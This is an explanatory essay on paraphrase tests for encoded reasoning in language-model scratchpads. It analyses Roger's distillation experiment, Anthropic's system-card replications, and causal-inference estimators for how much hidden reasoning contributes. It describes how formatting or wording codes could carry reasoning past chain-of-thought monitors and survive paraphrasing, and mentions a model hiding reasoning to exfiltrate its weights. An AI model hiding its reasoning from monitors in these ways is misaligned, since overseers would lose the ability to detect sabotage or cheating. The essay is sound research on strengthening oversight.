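# Estimating how much encoded reasoning contributes when paraphrasing removes only part of it

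## The paraphrase test for encoded reasoning and the problem of partial removal

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. For example, a model asked to find the fourth corner of a rectangle might label the three known corners, compute the differences between them, try an idea, abandon it, and try another before settling on an answer. AI companies train their strongest models to reason at length like this, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The reasoning is usually separate from the reply to the user, in what researchers call a scratchpad. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls it extended thinking.

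Safety researchers care about the scratchpad because a person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read it for signs that the model plans to cheat on a test or sabotage a task. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) describes this monitoring as useful for spotting concerning behaviour and for strengthening control protocols, the procedures that keep an untrusted model from doing damage.

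There are two reasons to expect the text to be informative. A standard model produces each word using a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row before writing something down, so longer calculations have to go through the text. The model also learned to write by imitating human writing, so it should start out using words with roughly their ordinary meanings. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure of hidden computation on these two ideas, but acknowledges that later training can make the reasoning illegible in practice.

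Encoded reasoning is one way for the expectation to fail. A model encodes reasoning when it carries the reasoning in features of its text that a reader does not recognize as reasoning, and then uses it. In the stock example, a model writes a bulleted list when some intermediate quantity is even and a numbered list when it is odd, then chooses its next step twenty lines later according to which kind of list it used. A monitor sees an ordinary solution with a list in it and misses one bit of the calculation.

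Such a code can arise without anyone designing it and without the model intending to hide anything. Reinforcement learning on maths problems rewards correct answers. If some calculation takes many words to express in English, a formatting habit that happens to carry useful information could produce more correct answers and so become more common.

Encoded reasoning is easy to confuse with two other problems. One is unfaithfulness, where the displayed chain of thought does not correspond to the model's real reasoning at all. The other is message hiding, where a model puts a known piece of information into innocuous text without computing anything in that format. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* distinguishes both from steganographic reasoning, where the model does its calculation inside innocuous-looking text, and reserves "encoded reasoning" for openly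 illegible text. Most people who run paraphrase tests use "encoded reasoning" more broadly, for any reasoning that the wording carries and the reader misses, whether or not the text looks innocuous.

Prompting alone does little to make models encode useful reasoning in their text. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, asked 34 models to work out one problem while writing a plausible answer to an unrelated question. The current frontier models could not sustain this, and the hidden channel did worse than a baseline of meaningless filler text for every model and family of tasks. However, *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that models learn encoding schemes when training penalises what they write openly in their reasoning. Whether a particular model encodes reasoning, and how much, is therefore an empirical question. Half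 a point of accuracy from a model's choice of bullets would matter little, but if most of the useful reasoning is encoded in the wording, people who read the scratchpad for its plain meaning will miss it.

### Two forms of the test

A paraphrase test looks for a code in the wording of a model's reasoning by rewriting the reasoning, keeping its apparent meaning, and measuring the change in performance. The performance drop, δ, is accuracy with the original reasoning minus accuracy with the paraphrased reasoning. If the model relied on its choice of list markers, and the paraphrase scrambles them, δ should be positive.

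In inference-time paraphrasing, the model writes a stretch of reasoning and stops, a second model paraphrases it, and the first model continues from the paraphrase as though it had written it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes this setup with a paraphraser that stays fixed while the reasoning model trains. Developers could instead train without a paraphraser and switch one on only at deployment. If the model then performs no worse, they have some assurance that it was not relying on encoded reasoning.

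The paraphrase test goes back at least to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the opening of a chain of thought, let the model continue from there, and found accuracy almost unchanged. The result is mainly of historical interest now because their model wrote only short explanations on request, and companies had not yet begun to train models heavily on long reasoning, where encoded reasoning would be most likely to develop.

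The inference-time form usefully tests the same model that people will use, but the interruption may disrupt the model's reasoning whether or not that reasoning contains a code.

The distillation form of the test avoids the interruption. Researchers collect a large set of scratchpads from the reasoning model and paraphrase them. They then take two copies of the base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no training in reasoning, and fine-tune (train a little further) one on the original scratchpads and the other on the paraphrased ones. Each copy then solves new problems in the style it has learned, without anyone changing its text along the way. If the originals contained a code that helps the model reason, the copy trained on them should pick it up and do better.

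That last step assumes that the copy trained on the original scratchpads learns the code from them. If the fine-tuning is too brief for that, both copies will lack the code and score alike, even if the reasoning model depended on it heavily. One way to check is to compare that copy with the model that wrote the scratchpads. If the copy performs nearly as well, it has presumably learned whatever the model needed.

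### Ten thousand scratchpads from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The distillation form of the test comes from Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*. The experiment used 10,000 maths scratchpads that had led to correct answers, all from an early training checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them at temperature 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in word choice. The prompt told it to follow standardisation rules and use very common formatting, so that an unusual style would not hurt the base model's performance. Roger dropped both the original and the paraphrase when the paraphrase was more than 25% longer or shorter, which was the case for about one in ten.

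Roger's published samples illustrate how much the paraphrasing changed. In one, the model has to find the cosecant of 330 degrees. In the original, the model reasons in a chatty first person, gets the right answer early, and repeatedly rechecks it. The paraphrase adds stiff labels to the steps ("Doing substitution", "Doing computation") and replaces "Actually, hang on" with "This is wrong". It changes the wording a lot but leaves the mathematics and the order of the steps almost unchanged.

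Roger then tested both fine-tuned models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with 1,500 samples at temperature 1. Their pass@1 scores, the rate of correct answers on a single attempt, were very close. The model trained on original scratchpads also scored close to the model that had written them, which Roger took to rule out the possibility that the fine-tuning had been too short to pass on a code.

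Two baselines show that reasoning improved performance, so there was a gain that paraphrasing could have removed. Roger fine-tuned the base model to answer with an empty scratchpad, and separately to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which allows extra computation without any written reasoning. Both versions did poorly. Reasoning raised performance by more than 50 percentage points over no reasoning, and the opportunity for extra computation alone did not produce that gain.

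Some variations point the same way. Roger tried a second paraphrasing scheme that cut each scratchpad into chunks and rewrote them separately, which made the style less consistent. Scores came out slightly worse, but Roger had not filtered those paraphrases by length, so the comparison is not quite fair. Four weaker base models all did much worse than the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whichever scratchpads they learned from, and the choice between original and paraphrased made little difference to them. (Roger also tried deleting words at random, and called the results ambiguous.)

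The experiment covers a fairly narrow case. All the scratchpads came from runs with a relatively high thinking budget, so the model had little need to compress its reasoning. One commenter on the post doubted that maths would produce hidden reasoning at all without a penalty on length. Roger replied that companies do a huge amount of reinforcement learning on maths and programming, where training may already reward a code because English is inefficient. He added that some people had expected a lot of hidden reasoning even under mild length control, and the result counts against that expectation. Roger agreed that scratchpads with a smaller budget would be worth testing.

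A code could help a model discover good strategies during reinforcement learning and then become unnecessary, because the strategies can be stated in plain words. Paraphrased scratchpads would then teach the base model as well as the originals do. Roger acknowledges this possibility in a footnote. A small drop in performance therefore shows that the finished reasoning does not need the code, but not whether the code helped produce it.

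### Five times the gap

A more basic difficulty is that paraphrasing may leave a code intact. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) objects that if the paraphrased scratchpads still carry the signal, both fine-tuned models have access to it and will perform alike. Equal scores could therefore mean either that no code existed or that the paraphraser failed to destroy it.

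A commenter had raised the same problem under Roger's post in 2025. Suppose the original model tends to write an equation after a numbered list, and the paraphraser turns every numbered list into a bulleted one. The equation still tends to follow a list, so the base model can learn the link from the bulleted lists instead. The commenter asked how Roger could distinguish a paraphrase that failed to break the link from a model that never relied on it.

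Roger accepted the concern. A consistent swap would indeed do nothing. But a paraphraser that always writes bullets, whatever the original had, destroys the information, and so does one that chooses between bullets and numbers at random. The standardisation rules were there to produce the one effect and the sampling at temperature 1 the other. Roger conceded that it was unclear how far the actual paraphrases had gone in this direction. Then came the argument with which this whole subject is concerned. It is short, and goes roughly like this:

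1. On inspection, the paraphrases show a decent amount of standardisation, and the random sampling visibly varies the syntax.
2. It would therefore be very surprising if the paraphrasing had not broken a decent chunk of the link between syntax and reasoning, say at least 20% of it.
3. If a fifth of the link is gone and the score has fallen by some amount, losing the whole link should cost at most about five times as much.
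4. Five times the observed gap is about 7 percentage points of pass@1.
5. The gain from having a chain of thought is over 50 points, so 7 is "not very frightening".

Working backwards, the observed gap must have been about 1.4 points.

The argument is attractive because it gets a number out of what looked like a hopeless ambiguity. The gap equals the code's contribution if the paraphraser is perfect, and tells us nothing if it is useless. Roger's paraphraser was surely somewhere in between, and the argument needs only a lower bound on how well it worked. A modest bound seems enough, such as assuming that paraphrasing destroys at least a fifth of the code.

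The estimate depends heavily on the floor, though. The same gap implies a contribution of under 3 points if the paraphrasing broke half of the link, but 28 points, more than half of a 50-point gain, if it broke only a twentieth. Roger arrived at 20% by reading paraphrases and judging them, which is sensible, but nobody had put a known code into the scratchpads and measured how much of it survived paraphrasing.

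The multiplier also applies to the noise. Roger puts the standard error of each score at about 1 point. If the two scores are independent, the gap between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, as large as the gap. The actual standard error is probably somewhat lower because both models answered the same questions. Still, a true gap of 4 points would not be grossly inconsistent with the data, and multiplying that by five gives 20 points. Seven points is therefore better read as a central estimate under the 20% assumption than as an upper limit.

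Roger said that a gap of about 5 points on some future model would be very concerning, because it would make it more likely that most of the reasoning was encoded. Multiplying 5 by five gives 25 points, about half of what the chain of thought contributes. The difference between a reassuring gap of 1.4 points and a very concerning one of 5 is small for a test with a standard error of a point or more.

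A later edit to the comment adds a caveat about diminishing returns. Comparing 7 points with 50 suggests that the code does a seventh of the reasoning, but that follows only if accuracy rises evenly with the amount of reasoning, which it may well not. Perhaps the first few visible lines of a solution account for 45 of the 50 points, and everything after them adds only the remaining 5. In that case, a code that adds 7 points could contain a large part of the reasoning. Roger was unsure how much this undermines the argument, since Roger worries most about a model that can reason about something without leaking any sign of it. Accuracy on maths problems is an indirect measure of that ability.

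### The test in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has since made the experiment part of how it assesses new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a document published with the model in February to describe its abilities and safety tests, has a section on ruling out encoded content that follows Roger's procedure. Anthropic took 11,000 maths transcripts from reinforcement learning, with scratchpads and no tool use, and paraphrased them with Claude Sonnet 4. It used a new prompt because the old paraphraser had too often copied large chunks unchanged. This copying also matters for the 2025 result, because a copied chunk keeps any code it contained. Anthropic then fine-tuned the Opus 4.6 base model on either the original or the paraphrased scratchpads and tested both versions on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, with 16 attempts per problem.

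Anthropic describes the two results as "very similar" and shows them in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, but doesn't give the accuracies in the text. The contest has 30 problems, and each score is based on 480 answers, about a third of Roger's sample. The standard error for each model's accuracy on those 30 problems could therefore be as high as 2.3 percentage points. A multiplier of five would increase that error to more than 11 points.

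Roger had argued from a floor of 20%, but the card does not use a multiplier. Anthropic instead writes that paraphrasing would have "largely erased" any encoded information, but does not measure how much. It first concludes that information the Sonnet 4 paraphrase did not preserve made no meaningful contribution to performance. This is close to a restatement of the result and is statistically sound. Anthropic then infers that most of the information the model uses on maths tasks is likely human-understandable. This second step assumes that a human reader would understand whatever the paraphrase did preserve, which is in doubt if part of a code can survive paraphrasing.

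Anthropic ran the test again for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in April, reports using 9,000 transcripts, the same Sonnet 4 paraphraser, and an internal maths benchmark in place of AIME, and again finding "very similar" performance. It words its conclusion the same way, but adds a warning that the likely absence of encoded reasoning does not mean the model always writes down what a monitor would need to know. In both tests, Anthropic used scratchpads from a checkpoint before the final version, arguing that encoded reasoning would emerge gradually, if at all, and that most of the reinforcement learning was already done by then.

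Not every card since has included the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, has no section on encoded content.

There are now more reasons to want a trustworthy version of the test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function and also affected Opus 4.6. When the reward can depend on what the reasoning looks like, a model may learn to make it look good, and models have learned codes under this kind of pressure in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes the reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. By September 2026, Anthropic was ranking Claude Mythos 5.1 among the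 most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own extended thinking. None of this is evidence of encoded reasoning in these models, but it makes a finding that "the two scores were very similar" less reassuring than it was for an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Both the cautious and the confident versions of the argument divide the performance drop, δ, by the fraction broken, π, which is the share of the encoded signal that the paraphrase destroys. Roger divides 1.4 points by 0.2 to get 7. Anthropic's phrase "largely erased" amounts to treating π as close to 1, so the division barely changes the result. In both cases the quantity of interest is the full-erasure effect, τ, which is the drop that would follow if the encoded signal were destroyed in every text and nothing else changed. Nobody observes τ directly. The hope is that δ/π equals τ, or at least that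 dividing δ by a lower bound on π gives an upper bound on τ.

The figure "at least 20% of the link" is ambiguous. Paraphrasing could wipe out the code completely in only one scratchpad out of five, or it could remove a fifth of the code from every scratchpad. Dividing the drop by the fraction broken gives the same estimate in both cases, but there is no obvious reason why the true contribution of encoded reasoning should be the same. So before anyone relies on the 7 points, or on a similar figure for a newer model, they need to know which premises must hold for the result of that division to mean what Roger takes it to mean.

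## What dividing by the fraction broken estimates

Trials have the same problem when some people skip the treatment. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) examines how to estimate a programme's effect when some of the people assigned to it never turn up. The method, now named after Bloom, consists of a single division.

Little and Yau (1998), in *Statistical Techniques for Analyzing Data From Prevention Trials*, use it on a trial in Michigan for people who had recently lost their jobs. The organisers randomly assigned participants either to five half-day job-search seminars or to a booklet of advice, and nearly half of those assigned to the seminars stayed away. Among the lower-risk participants, depression scores rose by an average of 0.016 in the seminar group and 0.057 in the booklet group. That gap of 0.041 understates what the seminars did for the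 people who went, since 44% of the seminar group never saw one. Little and Yau divide 0.041 by 0.56, the share who attended, and get 0.073. (The effect was not statistically significant, but the arithmetic is what matters here.)

The 0.073 is an estimate of the seminars' effect on people who attend when offered a place. The people who stayed at home may have been more depressed, busier, or closer to finding work, and the seminars might have helped them more or less. Roger's multiplication by five is the same operation, with scratchpads in place of jobseekers and a broken code in place of attendance, so its result applies only to scratchpads whose code the paraphrasing breaks.

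### Two possible results for every text

Statisticians make the restriction precise with potential outcomes, which are the results that a single unit would have under each of two conditions. In the inference-time form of the test, a model continues from a passage it has already written. Y(intact) is the chance that the model reaches the right answer if the code in the passage still works, and Y(broken) is the chance if something has destroyed the code and left everything else alone. The difference, Y(intact) − Y(broken), is the code's contribution in that passage. If scrambling the list markers in one passage lowers the chance of success from 80% to 70%, the code contributes 10 percentage points there.

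The full-erasure effect, τ, is the average of this difference over all the texts. The complier effect is the average over only those texts whose code the paraphrase breaks. The term "complier" comes from trials, where it means someone who takes the treatment if and only if assigned to it.

The performance drop, δ, is neither of these. It compares all the original texts with all the paraphrased ones, whether or not the code broke, just as the 0.041 compares everyone assigned to a seminar with everyone assigned a booklet. Trial statisticians call this an intention-to-treat effect. NCEE's *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* (2009), a US government report on education trials, explains that a small effect can mean either that few people complied or that the treatment did little for those who did. A school would try to improve attendance in the first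 case and might drop the programme in the second. In a paraphrase test, a small δ can likewise mean either that the paraphraser is weak or that the code contributes little.

These definitions assume that the paraphrase either destroys the code in a text or leaves it fully working, and π is the share of texts in which it destroys the code. If every text loses a fifth of its code, which is the other way to read Roger's 20%, the derivation below does not apply. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments, warns that the usual estimator is biased when people receive only part of a treatment, such as two sessions out of three.

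### From the drop to the complier effect

The derivation takes four steps.

1. Divide the texts into those whose code the paraphrase breaks, a share π, and those whose code survives, a share 1 − π. The overall drop is a weighted average of the drops in the two groups: δ = π × (drop among broken texts) + (1 − π) × (drop among surviving texts).
2. In a surviving text, the model has the same working code before and after paraphrasing. If paraphrasing affects performance only by breaking the code, the drop there is zero.
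3. In a broken text, the drop is Y(intact) − Y(broken). Call the average of these drops C. This is the complier effect.
4. So δ = π × C, and therefore C = δ/π.

Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved a more general version that allows some people in the comparison group to get the treatment too, as when someone assigned to the booklet finds a seminar elsewhere. The denominator then becomes the difference between the two groups' treatment rates. Many textbooks call this ratio the Wald estimator. In a paraphrase test, the original texts keep whatever code the model gave them, so the comparison group's treatment rate is zero and the ratio reduces to Bloom's.

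Little and Yau list five assumptions behind the division, and each has a counterpart for paraphrased texts:

1. The two groups are comparable to begin with. Trials achieve this by random assignment. A paraphrase test can use the same texts in both groups, as long as anyone who discards a bad paraphrase also discards its original, as Roger did.
2. Paraphrasing affects performance only by breaking the code (exclusion). A paraphrase that confuses the model with stiff wording would violate this.
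3. Paraphrasing never restores or strengthens a code (monotonicity).
4. The paraphrase breaks the code in at least some texts. Otherwise the division is by zero.
5. What happens to one text does not affect the results for the others (no interference).

A paraphrase test with perfectly matched texts measures δ well, but the step from δ to C still depends on exclusion. Random assignment has the same limitation, although Little and Yau observe that Bloom's original account implied it was enough. It makes 0.041 a fair estimate of the effect of being assigned to a seminar, but doesn't establish that assignment had no effect on the people who stayed at home. Little and Yau suggest that somebody who was offered help and couldn't use it may have been more demoralised than if nobody had offered. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996), in *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, set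 out the assumptions under which the ratio is an average causal effect for compliers. Without those assumptions, the ratio can still be calculated, but it can't be interpreted as that effect.

Suppose a model gets 80% of problems right when it continues from its original texts and 76% from paraphrases. The paraphraser breaks the code in 40% of the texts. After paraphrasing, the model scores 70% on those texts and 80% on the rest.

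| Texts | Share of all texts | Accuracy with originals | Accuracy with paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code broken | 40% | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Code survives | 60% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| All texts | 100% | 80% | 76% | 4 points |

Researchers who saw only the bottom row but somehow knew that π was 40% could divide 4 by 0.4 to recover the 10 in the top row.

Comparing scores on the broken and surviving paraphrases can give the wrong complier effect. It gives the right one in the table (80 − 70 = 10) because the model does equally well on both kinds of text before paraphrasing. Suppose instead that the code tends to break on harder problems, where the model scores 74% with the originals and 64% with the paraphrases. The surviving texts come from easier problems, where it scores 84% with both. The overall scores are still 80% and 76%, and the complier effect is still 10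 points, but comparing broken with surviving paraphrases gives 20 points. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) warns against comparing units by the treatment they received, because those that receive it may differ from the others in ways that affect the outcome.

### Running the same text both ways

Imbens and Angrist start from the fact that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Someone who attended the seminars can't also have skipped them, so trials have to compare averages across different groups of people.

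Texts are much easier to work with. Researchers can save a passage and have the model continue from both the original and the paraphrase, a hundred times each if they like, because no run affects another. This gives an estimate of the drop for each text.

If researchers can also see which texts lost their code, they don't need to divide. Little and Yau likewise note that if we knew everyone's compliance status, we could compare treated and untreated compliers. In the example, researchers would pick out the 40% of texts whose code broke and report that accuracy on them fell 10 points, from 80% to 70%. They would still need to assume that the paraphrase did no other damage to those texts, but they would no longer need any assumption about the texts whose code survived.

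The direct comparison is also less noisy, because dividing the drop δ by π also magnifies its error. With 1,000 texts, each run once in each form, the 4-point drop has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the runs are independent. Dividing by 0.4 raises that to 4.6 points. Comparing only the 400 broken texts with their own originals gives a standard error of about 3.0 points, because it leaves out the other 600 texts, which add only noise.

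If the paraphraser samples its words at random, as Roger's did, the same text might lose its code in one paraphrase and keep it in the next. The simplest approach is to classify each paraphrase separately by whether it broke the code. A text whose code breaks half the time then counts half as much towards the complier effect as one whose code always breaks.

Researchers can tell whether a paraphrase broke the code only if they know what the code is. They know a planted code, but the paraphrase test exists to look for codes that nobody has identified. Labeling a text "broken" because the model did worse on its paraphrase would be circular. Some texts will show a drop by chance, and selecting those would produce a large complier effect from noise alone. For an unknown code, then, researchers usually have only δ and an estimate of π from another source.

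### When one model learns from all the texts

So far each text has had its own result. In the distillation form of the test, the texts share one result, because a single copy of the base model learns from all the paraphrased scratchpads together. The effect of a broken code in one scratchpad on that copy's accuracy depends on what the other scratchpads contain, so the assumption of no interference fails.

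Dividing by the fraction broken could overestimate or underestimate how much the encoded reasoning contributes. Suppose the paraphraser breaks the code in 40% of the scratchpads, and a copy that never learned the code would score 10 points lower than one that did. A copy trained on the paraphrased scratchpads might imitate the mixture in its training data and use the code in about 60% of its own solutions. Then δ, the drop in its score, would be about 4 points, and dividing by 0.4 would correctly give 10.

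But the copy might learn the code from the 60% of scratchpads that still have it and use it in nearly every solution, so δ would be close to zero, and dividing by 0.4 would leave it close to zero. Or the broken examples might make the code look so unreliable that the copy never picks it up. δ would then be the full 10 points, and dividing by 0.4 would give 25.

I would not assume the first case without evidence, and the second is a real problem for the argument that multiplies by five.

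If a fifth of Roger's 10,000 scratchpads lost their code completely, the copy would still learn it from the other 8,000, and the gap between the two copies could be negligible however much the code contributed. Researchers could test which case is typical by planting a useful code, breaking it in a known share of the scratchpads, and plotting the copy's accuracy as that share rises from 0 to 100%. Dividing by π works only if the plot is close to a straight line.

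### The texts whose code survives

In the inference-time form, all five assumptions might hold, and δ/π would then equal the complier effect. That still isn't the full-erasure effect. Let S be the average worth of the code in the texts where it survives. Then:

τ = π × C + (1 − π) × S

δ = π × C + (1 − π) × 0

The two lines differ only in the last term. The surviving texts contribute nothing to the drop because the paraphrase left their code working, but they would contribute S if it were broken. So δ/π equals τ only when S equals C, that is, when the surviving codes are worth as much, on average, as the broken ones.

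In the example, C is 10 points and 60% of the texts keep their code. Then τ is 10 if the code in those texts is also worth 10 points (S = 10), 4 if it is worth nothing, and 22 if it is worth 30 points. The table is the same in all three cases because paraphrasing never removes the code from those texts.

*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* describes a partial check, which is to compare the groups where the data allow it. In the example, the model scores 80% on the originals of both the broken and the surviving texts. This is mildly reassuring, but the code is intact in all of those originals, and we can't use that paraphraser to test how the model would score on the surviving texts without it.

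Economists disagree about whether an effect estimated only for compliers is useful. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE" (the local average treatment effect, or complier effect). The paper defends the estimate on the grounds that the setting is second-best and compliers are the only group whose average effect the data can credibly identify. This defence is reasonable when compliers are of interest in themselves, as in a study Imbens and Angrist discuss that used the Vietnam draft lottery to estimate how military service affected earnings. Its compliers are men who would have served with a low lottery number but not with a high one, and somebody deciding how to compensate conscripts would want to know how service affected those men's earnings.

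The compliers in a paraphrase test are texts with fragile codes, but safety researchers have, if anything, more reason to worry about codes that survive paraphrasing. A code that a model relies on heavily has to work despite the randomness in the model's own choice of words, so training may favour codes that repeat the information or spread it over many words, which would also make them harder for a paraphraser to remove. A code could also use features that a paraphraser tries to preserve, such as the order of the steps or which cases are checked first. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a small model learns to turn arbitrary data into ordinary sentences. The meaning of those sentences carries the data, so no faithful paraphrase would break the code.

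The opposite is also possible. Exact wording can hold a lot of information, and a code that uses all of it might be both very useful and very easy to destroy. S would then be smaller than C, and the division would overstate τ. Nobody knows which pattern is more common in codes that arise from training, and the convenient assumption that S and C are the same on average has little support.

S can also be small because many of the surviving texts never had a code. Suppose only half of all texts have one. The 40% that broke are then four-fifths of the texts with a code. Dividing 4 points by 0.4 gives 10 points per broken text, but if every code adds 10 points, the average over all texts is 5, which is what dividing by 0.8 gives. So it matters whether "40% broken" means 40% of all texts or 40% of those with a code. Dividing by the share of all texts gives the complier effect, while dividing by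 the share of texts with a code gives the full-erasure effect, provided that broken and surviving codes add the same amount.

If Roger's floor of 20% is right, and paraphrasing breaks the code in at least a fifth of the texts, then the complier effect is at most five times the drop, leaving aside noise and the other assumptions. τ can be larger than that because it also includes the texts where the code survives. For example, with a drop of 1.4 points and π at exactly 20%, the complier effect is 7 points. If the code in the other 80% of texts is worth 20 points, τ is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 20 = 17.4 points.

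A different paraphraser would have different compliers. EGAP's guide makes this point about trials, where a phone call and a cash payment may persuade different people to take part. In the earlier case where τ is 22 points, suppose a stronger paraphraser breaks the code in 70% of the texts. These are the original 40%, where the code contributes 10 points, and another 30%, where it contributes 30. The drop is then 13 points and the complier effect is 18.6, nearly double the earlier estimate, even though the model and its code haven't changed. If estimates rise like this as paraphrasers improve, researchers have some reason to think that the remaining codes contribute more than the ones already broken.

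### From a drop in accuracy to a share of the reasoning

If researchers managed to learn τ, they would probably want to express it as a share of the total gain from reasoning, as Roger did by comparing 7 points with 50. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* defines a share of this kind. It compares a Receiver, which can read the code, with a Sentinel, a similarly capable model that can't. If a text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 30% to 80% and the Sentinel's from 30% to 70%, their gains are 50 and 40 points. The paper's normalised steganographic gap is then 1 − 40/50, or 20%, the fraction of the text's usefulness that only the Receiver can use.

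A paraphrase test with perfect erasure would give the same 20% if τ were 10 points and the total gain were 50. But the test compares one model's performance on two texts, whereas the steganographic gap compares different readers of the same text. The two measures agree only if a model that uses the code does as well once the code is erased as a model that never learned it. A model that still treats scrambled list markers as meaningful might do worse.

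The contributions of encoded reasoning and visible steps don't have to add up to the total gain, so 20% doesn't have to mean that a fifth of the reasoning is encoded and the visible steps do the rest. Suppose a model scores 30% with no reasoning, 70% with only visible steps, 60% with only encoded reasoning, and 80% with both. Removing the encoded reasoning lowers the score by 10 points and removing the visible steps lowers it by 20, which together make 30 points of a 50-point gain. Adding each separately to a model with no reasoning raises the score by 30 points for encoded reasoning and 40 for visible steps, or 70 altogether. Encoded reasoning therefore contributes 10 points if it is added last and 30 if it is added first, and both figures are valid.

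One reason for the overlap is that a model may replace encoded steps with visible ones. If a paraphrase scrambles the list markers that recorded whether a number was even, the model can look at the number again and write "n is even", which uses a few extra words but doesn't reduce accuracy. The paraphrase tests so far haven't measured whether models do this, but it seems especially likely when a model has plenty of room to think, as it did in the runs that Roger used. The same code might contribute much more under a tight limit on length.

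τ includes this kind of recovery. It is the drop after the model has made whatever use it can of the remaining text. That makes it a good measure of how much the model needs the code, and of how much accuracy developers would give up by paraphrasing everything the model writes. It is a poor measure of how much the model uses the code when nobody interferes. A model with a τ of zero could still do a third of its working in code every day, out of sight of the monitor, simply because it had no reason to write those steps out.

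τ is also an average over all the texts in the test. Sheffield and colleagues point out that even very strong paraphrasing could miss a model that used hidden reasoning only rarely, for something like copying its own weights out of the company. A handful of such texts would hardly move an average over thousands of maths problems.

### Paraphrasing too late

The timing of the paraphrase also matters. Suppose the model uses its list markers to keep track of a calculation, then writes the result in plain words as "so n is even." Paraphrasing after that sentence can scramble every list marker without hurting the model, because any decent paraphrase preserves the statement that n is even. The model might have gone wrong if the paraphrase had come just after the list, before the result was written down.

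Sheffield and colleagues note that infrequent paraphrasing is a problem because it destroys the hidden intermediate steps but keeps their output. Someone inspecting the rewritten text would find no trace of the code and would put π at 100%. The drop would still be zero, and so would δ/π, even if the model could not have reached its answer without the code.

The potential outcomes are correct here, because by the time the paraphraser acts, the code in that passage contributes nothing and Y(intact) equals Y(broken). But the test measures the code's effect in the finished passage, and researchers wanted to know its effect while the model was writing the passage. To measure that, they have to break the code before the model uses it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore consider paraphrasing the whole reasoning trace after every step, or every few steps. This takes a lot of computation, because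 the model normally saves its computations on earlier text and would have to redo them each time the text changed. It also gives the paraphraser many more chances to disrupt the reasoning in ways unrelated to a code.

Timing is less of a problem for the distillation form. Its paraphraser works on finished scratchpads, so the result of a hidden calculation will often remain in the training text, but the copy trained on that text has to solve new problems by itself. If the original model needed hidden steps to work out that n was even, the training text gives the conclusion without those steps. The copy can learn to write similar conclusions, but unless it has another way to work them out, it will often get them wrong and its accuracy will fall.

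## Measuring what fraction of the signal was broken

The organisers of the Michigan job-search trial took attendance, so Little and Yau knew how many of the seminar group came. Researchers in drug trials count leftover pills or test blood samples to check whether participants took the drug. A paraphrase test for an unknown code has no equivalent record of how much of the signal the paraphrase broke.

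Researchers usually substitute a planted code. They put a known signal into some texts, paraphrase them, and check how often a model given the code can still decode the signal. They then use the share of texts where decoding fails as a stand-in for π when they test for unknown codes.

### Six planted codes and two paraphrasers

The measurement closest to Roger's and Anthropic's tests is in an appendix to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, by Usman Anwar, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues. In their experiment, a model writes a summary of a loan application. In a separate run, the same model reads only the summary and decides whether to accept the applicant. The right decision depends entirely on the applicant's nationality, which the summary encodes but never states openly. A reader who knows the code can be right every time, but going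 by the applicant's finances gives the right decision only about 70% of the time.

Anwar and colleagues tried six codes. Two use the formatting of the summary, two use its word choice or phrasing, and two use its meaning. They also tried two paraphrasers, the same model with different prompts. Under the milder prompt, adapted from Roger's for text that isn't maths, the model must write in a standard style and keep every detail. Under the stronger one, it must disrupt anything that could carry a hidden signal, including formatting, vocabulary and sentence structure, while preserving the content.

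For each code, they paraphrased 1,000 new summaries once each and gave the results to the decoder, the model acting as reader. Before the summaries were paraphrased, the decoder was right 100% of the time with every code.

### From accuracy to a fraction

Suppose a paraphrase either destroys the code in a summary or leaves it fully readable, and that it destroys the code in a share π of the summaries. The decoder's accuracy after paraphrasing is then a weighted average:

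accuracy after = (1 − π) × original accuracy + π × no-signal accuracy

The no-signal accuracy is how often the decoder would be right without any help from the code. Rearranging gives:

π = (original accuracy − accuracy after) / (original accuracy − no-signal accuracy)

The all-or-nothing assumption is reasonable here, because each summary only has to convey one of two nationalities.

The no-signal accuracy is hard to pin down. With one of the formatting codes, the decoder scored 74% after the stronger paraphrase. If a decoder without the code can only guess, the no-signal accuracy is 50%, and the paraphraser broke the code in 26/50 = 52% of the summaries. If it can fall back on the finances and score 70%, the fraction is 26/30 = 87%. Dividing a 4-point drop by these fractions gives an estimated contribution from encoded reasoning of 7.7 or 4.6 points, respectively.

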